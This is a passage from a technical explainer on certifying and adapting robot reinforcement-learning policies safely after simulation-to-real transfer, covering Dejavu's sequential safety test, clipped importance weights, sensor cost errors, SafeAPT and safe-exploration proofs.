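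Cumulative weights can become very large in long runs. If every action in a run is just 1% more likely under the candidate, the weight after 1,000 steps is about 21,000, and a single run can dominate the average. Dejavu therefore clips the cumulative weight at a maximum, about 2.72 in the tests. Training also penalizes the candidate for moving away from the baseline, which keeps most weights near 1 but limits the policy to improving in small steps.

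### A bound that holds at every sample size

An average of weighted costs is only an estimate, and the test needs an upper bound. Dejavu gets one from an imaginary betting game. Let $Y_n$ be the weighted cost of run $n$ divided by the largest value it could have, so that it lies between 0 and 1. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the average of $Y$ is below some value $m$. After each run, the capital becomes

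$$K_n = K_{n-1}\,\big(1 + q_n\,(m - Y_n)\big),$$

where the gambler chooses the stake $q_n$ before seeing run $n$. If the true average is $m$, the game is fair, and by a result called Ville's inequality the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the true average is above $m$, the game is worse than fair. So once the capital reaches 20, the engineer can rule out an average of $m$ or more with 95% confidence. For a different error level $\alpha$, the capital has to reach $1/\alpha$.

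With $m = 0.1$ and a stake of 0.5, a run with no cost multiplies the capital by 1.05, and 62 such runs bring it to 20. A run with $Y = 0.5$ multiplies the capital by 0.8, which cancels the gains from between four and five runs with no cost.

Because the 5% covers all sample sizes at once, the engineer can check the result after every batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes. An ordinary confidence interval is valid only for a sample size chosen in advance, so checking it repeatedly gives an unsafe candidate many chances to pass.

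The smallest value of $m$ that the game can rule out, converted back into units of cost, is the upper bound $U_n$. Dejavu promotes the candidate if

$$U_n + \frac{\gamma^H c_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \le d,$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of one step and the second term allows for costs after the recording ends at step $H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 recorded steps, that term is only 0.004. With 100 steps it is 37, so short recordings work only if the task really ends with them.

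A candidate that is safe but close to the limit could take a very long time to pass. Dejavu can refuse it early if the capital is unlikely to reach its target within the data budget. A wrong refusal loses a good candidate but doesn't affect safety.

### An error budget for unlimited updates

If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe candidate, and the errors are independent, then twenty tests of unsafe candidates have a 64% chance of letting at least one through. Dejavu instead limits the total chance of error across all future tests and gives each test a share of it. The shares are $\frac12, \frac16, \frac1{12}$ and so on, which never add up to more than 1. In the experiments, the limit was 7.5%, with another 2.5% allowed for the possibility that the initial policy was never safe.

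Such shares soon become tiny, so a test that promotes its candidate passes its error level on to the next test. If the promoted candidate is safe, the test has used none of its error allowance. If it is unsafe, the guarantee has already failed, and later tests can't make it fail again. With the published settings, the first test's error level is 1.9%. If every candidate passes, the level rises to 2.7%, then 3.2%, and approaches 4.8%. After refusing a candidate, Dejavu reuses the recorded runs to test the next one, at a lower error level set aside beforehand.

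The guarantee requires that no candidate dep
end on data or test results from the current baseline. So an engineer whose candidate fails can't tighten the simulated limit in response and test the new candidate on the same runs. Engineers also can't use those runs to correct the simulator's cost function, as the methods in the previous section would. They can use runs of earlier baselines for this, because Dejavu starts a new set of recordings after each promotion.

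High-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), which Thomas and colleagues proposed in 2015, already tested candidate policies on data from another policy. According to Tangri and Calliess, HCPI fixes the amount of data in advance, and the chance that it deploys at least one unsafe policy grows with the number of tests. In their comparison, HCPI had a 7.5% error level per test and enough data for about 30 tests in each of the two larger benchmarks. Those error levels add up to more than 200%, so their sum puts no limit on the overall chance of an unsafe deployment.

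### Three benchmarks without a robot

All of Dejavu's tests took place in simulation. The "production environment" was a second simulator with different dynamics.

| Task | A step has a cost of 1 when | Cost limit | How "production" differed from the training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Speed exceeds 3.21 m/s | 5 | Motors 10–30% stronger, up to 10% less mass, up to 20% less damping |
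| Navigation | The robot is in a hazard or by a wall | 8 | Motors 10–30% stronger, 10–35% less damping, actions one step late |
| Icy lake (a 4 × 4 grid) | The agent is on an icy tile | 1.4 | Success parameter of 0.30–0.40 instead of 0.50 |

Over 20 training runs per task, Dejavu stayed within its lifetime error budget in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. HCPI was also safe but barely improved on the initial policy. CPO, an established constrained algorithm that trained directly in production, earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the limit. SPiDR, the disagreement-penalty method, stayed safe and used no production data for training. But the researchers chose its penalty weight by trying four or five values per task in the production environment, and did not count the data from those trials.

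Twenty training runs are too few to confirm an error rate of 10%. Even if none of the 20 had deployed an unsafe policy, the true rate could still be almost 14%.

Dejavu also needs a lot of data. In the running task, it used an average of 9.57 million production steps. A real robot that takes 20 steps a second would need about 133 hours of continuous operation to collect them. This is less of an obstacle for a fleet of robots already in operation, since the baseline produces the data during normal work.

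### What a wrong simulated cost does to the test

Tangri and Calliess assume that the simulator and the real environment share a cost function, but their safety proof doesn't depend on this assumption because their test uses only costs recorded in the real environment. If the simulated cost is wrong, the candidate policies will be worse, and the test should reject them or take longer to accept them.

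How long it takes depends on the slack, the distance between the candidate's real cost and the limit. The paper gives a lower bound on the slack in terms of the simulated limit $d_{\text{sim}}$ and a dynamics error $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$. Adding the cost term from the earlier two-part split gives

$$\text{slack} \;\ge\; (d - d_{\text{sim}}) - \varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar\rho_{\text{sim}}^{\pi}}\big[c_{\text{true}}(s,a) - c_{\text{sim}}(s,a)\big],$$

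leaving out the small term for costs after step $H$. (The last term is a derivation, and it assumes that the robot records the true cost.) The simulated limit equalled the real one in all three benchmarks, so the theory did not promise that any candidate would pass.

The number of runs needed is, on average, at least

$$2\,\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{X_{\max} - d}{\text{slack}},$$

where $X_{\max}$ is the largest possible weighted cost of a run. In the running task, $X_{\max}$ is about 272, because the weight can reach 2.72 and the discounted cost 100. The table applies this to the first test, for a candidate with a simulated cost of 2, a limit of 5 and no dynamics error.

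| Discounted time with missed events | Real cost | Slack | Runs needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 3 | At least 707 |
| 1% | 3 | 2 | At least 1,061 |
| 2% | 4 | 1 | At least 2,122 |
| 3% | 5 | 0 | No finite number |

The experiments allowed 1,024 new runs per test in this task. A simulator that misses events in 1% of discounted time can therefore turn a candidate that would usually pass into one that is still safe but would often fail. If training keeps exploiting the same fault in the simulated cost, one candidate after another may fail the test. The robot then keeps its safe baseline policy and does not improve.

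### When the robot's own log is wrong

Errors in the recorded cost are more dangerous, because the certificate applies to whatever the log contains. Random errors that average to zero are harmless to the guarantee, since the theorem allows the cost of a given state and action to vary. They only make the test slower. An offset is different. If the sensor under-reports the cost by up to $b$ per step, a candidate can pass with a true cost of up to

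$$d + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

To restore the guarantee, the engineer has to test against a limit of $d - b/(1-\gamma)$, which leaves the same margin as for a uniform error in the simulated cost. (This is a derivation.) The lower limit also reduces the slack, so even a small sensor error slows certification.

This margin is useless for a yes-or-no cost, where a known miss rate works better. If the log omits a third of the true cost, as in the earlier hospital robot example, a true limit of 25 becomes a recorded limit of 16.7. The miss rate has to hold for the candidate policy, not the baseline.

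The engineer could also use the statistically corrected cost from the previous section in the test. With a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, a step's corrected cost ranges from −0.008 to 1.67. The test would need rescaling to cover this wider range, which requires roughly two thirds more runs.

More tests won't reveal an offset in the sensor's cost readings, because the same sensor records the cost of every new baseline. An offset can also go undetected in the initial policy's cost if the engineer's only evidence that the policy is safe comes from its own log.

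### Overlap, clipped weights and rare events

The baseline's runs provide no data on the cost of actions the baseline never takes. Suppose the baseline always takes the slow corridor and the candidate always takes the fast one, which has a true cost of 20. Every recorded run then has a weight of zero, so the candidate's estimated cost is 0 and it passes as quickly as any candidate can.

Tangri and Calliess's assumption of bounded weights doesn't appear to rule this out, although they write that it does. The assumption applies only to runs that the baseline produces, and those contain no action with an unbounded weight. The proof therefore needs overlap as a separate assumption, meaning that the baseline has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. The policies in the experiments were probabilistic enough to satisfy overlap formally.

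With clipping, the test can accept a candidate that exceeds the cost limit even when the baseline's behavior overlaps a little with the candidate's. If the baseline takes the fast corridor in one run out of a hundred, those runs should get a weight of 100. Clipping reduces the weight to 2.72, so the estimated cost is about $0.01 \times 2.72 \times 20 = 0.54$, far below the limit of 5. The test would therefore accept the candidate, although the penalty for moving away from the baseline makes such an extreme candidate unlikely.

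The engineer can detect both problems in the logs by averaging the clipped weights. This average, the retained mass, is 1 with full overlap and no clipping. In the corridor example it is 0.027 with one fast run in a hundred and 0 with no fast runs. The paper proves that clipping lowers the estimated cost by at most $c_{\max}\sum_t \gamma^t(1 - \text{retained mass at step } t)$. The next table gives this bound for the benchmarks, assuming the reported average retained mass applies at every step.

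| Task | Average retained mass | Possible underestimate | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running | 0.80 | 20 | 5 |
| Navigation | 0.92 | 8 | 8 |
| Icy lake | 0.98 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The clip did alter the weights, although the guarantee assumes it never does. In the first two tasks, the possible underestimate is at least as large as the limit. The real error was probably much smaller, because the bound assumes that every clipped run has the maximum cost at every step. But the theorem does not explain the good results in these tasks, which are experimental.

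Even with perfect weights, the certificate barely reflects rare severe events, because it bounds an average. A crash with a cost of 100 that happens once in 10,000 runs adds only 0.01 to that average. The engineer could raise the cost of a crash, but the number of runs needed grows with $c_{\max}$. If the worst step counts 20 times as much as before, the runs needed for a slack of 1 rise from 2,122 to about 43,000. A separate limit on the crash rate is clearer, but showing with 95% confidence that crashes happen in fewer than one run in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a crash, before any reweighting. If the crash comes from something the baseline rarely does, clipping also discounts the few runs that contain it more than any others.

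### Choosing among simulated policies by cautious trials

Dejavu doesn't work for a robot with a fully deterministic policy or no safe baseline. *SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) runs new policies on the real robot from the start but carefully selects which one to try next.

The method first builds a large collection of policies in simulation. In the real experiment, a Kuka arm hits a hockey puck towards a target, and each policy in the collection sends the puck to a different part of the table. The safety score of a shot is the puck's smallest distance from the edge. Each policy is simulated under several friction values, and for each part of the table the method keeps the policy with the best worst-case score.

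On the real arm, a Gaussian process predicts each policy's safety score. This is a statistical model that returns an average $\mu$ and an uncertainty $\sigma$, and it starts from the simulated scores. After every shot, it shifts its predictions for similar policies towards the measured score. The robot then tries the policy that promises the most improvement in reward among those with

$$\mu - \kappa\sigma \ge \text{safety limit}.$$

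If the model is accurate, the probability that a trial breaks the limit is at most $\Phi(-\kappa)$, or 2.3% for $\kappa = 2$. Over 15 trials, these probabilities can add up to 34%.

Kaushik and colleagues repeated the real experiment eight times, with 15 shots each. The puck had to stay at least 10 cm from the edge, and a ceiling camera measured its position.

| Method | Highest reward before a violation (maximum 1) | Violations per 15 shots |
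|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0.97 | 0.0 |
| Without learning safety from real shots | 0.89 | 4.4 |
| Collection built with one friction value | 0.79 | 3.0 |
| Constrained search without a collection | 0.43 | 0.7 |

No violations in 120 shots is a good result on real hardware, but the true violation rate could still be as high as about 2.5% per shot, assuming the shots were independent. The second row is the most relevant to cost mismatch. Its policies had been as safe as possible across a range of simulated friction values, yet relying on their simulated scores led to violations in more than a quarter of shots.

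SafeAPT compares the simulated safety score with the measured one, so it corrects a wrong score without identifying whether friction or the cost function caused the error. As in the car tests, the comparison can't reveal an error that both scores share, such as a table edge that the simulator and the real scoring software both place 5 cm too far out.

The method is weakest in the first real trials, when the model relies almost entirely on simulation. Kaushik and colleagues tuned the model's uncertainty by transferring policies from one simulator to another with different dynamics. This tuning accounts for how far scores shift when dynamics such as friction are wrong, but not when the cost function is wrong. An engineer who suspects cost mismatch would have to raise $\kappa$ or the initial uncertainty by hand.

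### Adapting the policy on the robot

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* keeps training the policy on the real robot. In simulation, the policy learns from the simulator's exact costs. On the robot, it learns from recorded costs that may be noisy or delayed, under a cost limit ten times stricter than in simulation. A penalty discourages changes to the network weights that mattered most in simulation, so that the policy can still handle other conditions.

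In one experiment, a real Kuka arm had to reach a target quickly without turning its joints too far. Adapting the policy for reward alone made the arm overshoot and hit its safety limits, and it did not recover during the experiment. When the adaptation also accounted for cost, the arm slowed near the target or stayed further from it, and its average cost fell below that of the unadapted policy.

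In a second experiment, the arm had to grasp a box without colliding with its stand. After 100 real episodes, the success rate had risen from 20% to 60%, and the average collision penalty had fallen from 0.1 to 0. All the success rates from the five training runs are multiples of 20%, so they may come from as few as one grasp per run.

The method does not certify policies, because each updated policy controls the robot before anyone has bounded its cost. The stricter limit only makes violations less likely. Training also uses the recorded cost, so the robot learns to treat events its sensor misses as having no cost. Joint encoders made this unlikely in the reaching task, but it could easily happen with a collision detector.

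### Safe exploration with a proof

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) prove that their method keeps a robot safe throughout learning. The robot starts with a cautious policy, which can come from a simulator. It explores with the help of a learned model of its dynamics and returns to the cautious policy when the model's predictions don't rule out danger.

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw many possible versions of the real dynamics from a Gaussian process, which can use a simulator as its starting model. Before each episode, they look for a policy that stays within the cost limit in every version. As real data accumulates, the versions become more alike and the robot can act less cautiously. The proof requires a known bound $B$ on how far the starting model is from reality, and at least one policy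 that is safe for every error within a range set by $B$.

It also requires enough samples that at least one is close to the real dynamics, and the number needed grows very quickly with $B$. For a state with three components, $B = 2$ and a moderate accuracy requirement (an accuracy term of 1), the formula gives about 24,000 samples at 95% confidence. Vignola and colleagues say far fewer are enough in practice, and they report safe learning both in simulation and on real hardware.

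The samples in this second method differ only in their dynamics, so they all share any error in the cost function, as with a robust CMDP. More exploration won't correct that error, because the robot updates only its model of motion. An engineer could add the recorded cost to the state, as in the earlier bookkeeping argument, so that the model learns it too. The proof would then cover only costs that vary smoothly, since the functions it allows can't jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold. (This extension is a derivation.) A graded cost, such as how far the robot enters a keep-out zone, would fit the theory better, provided $B$ also covers the error in the simulator's map.
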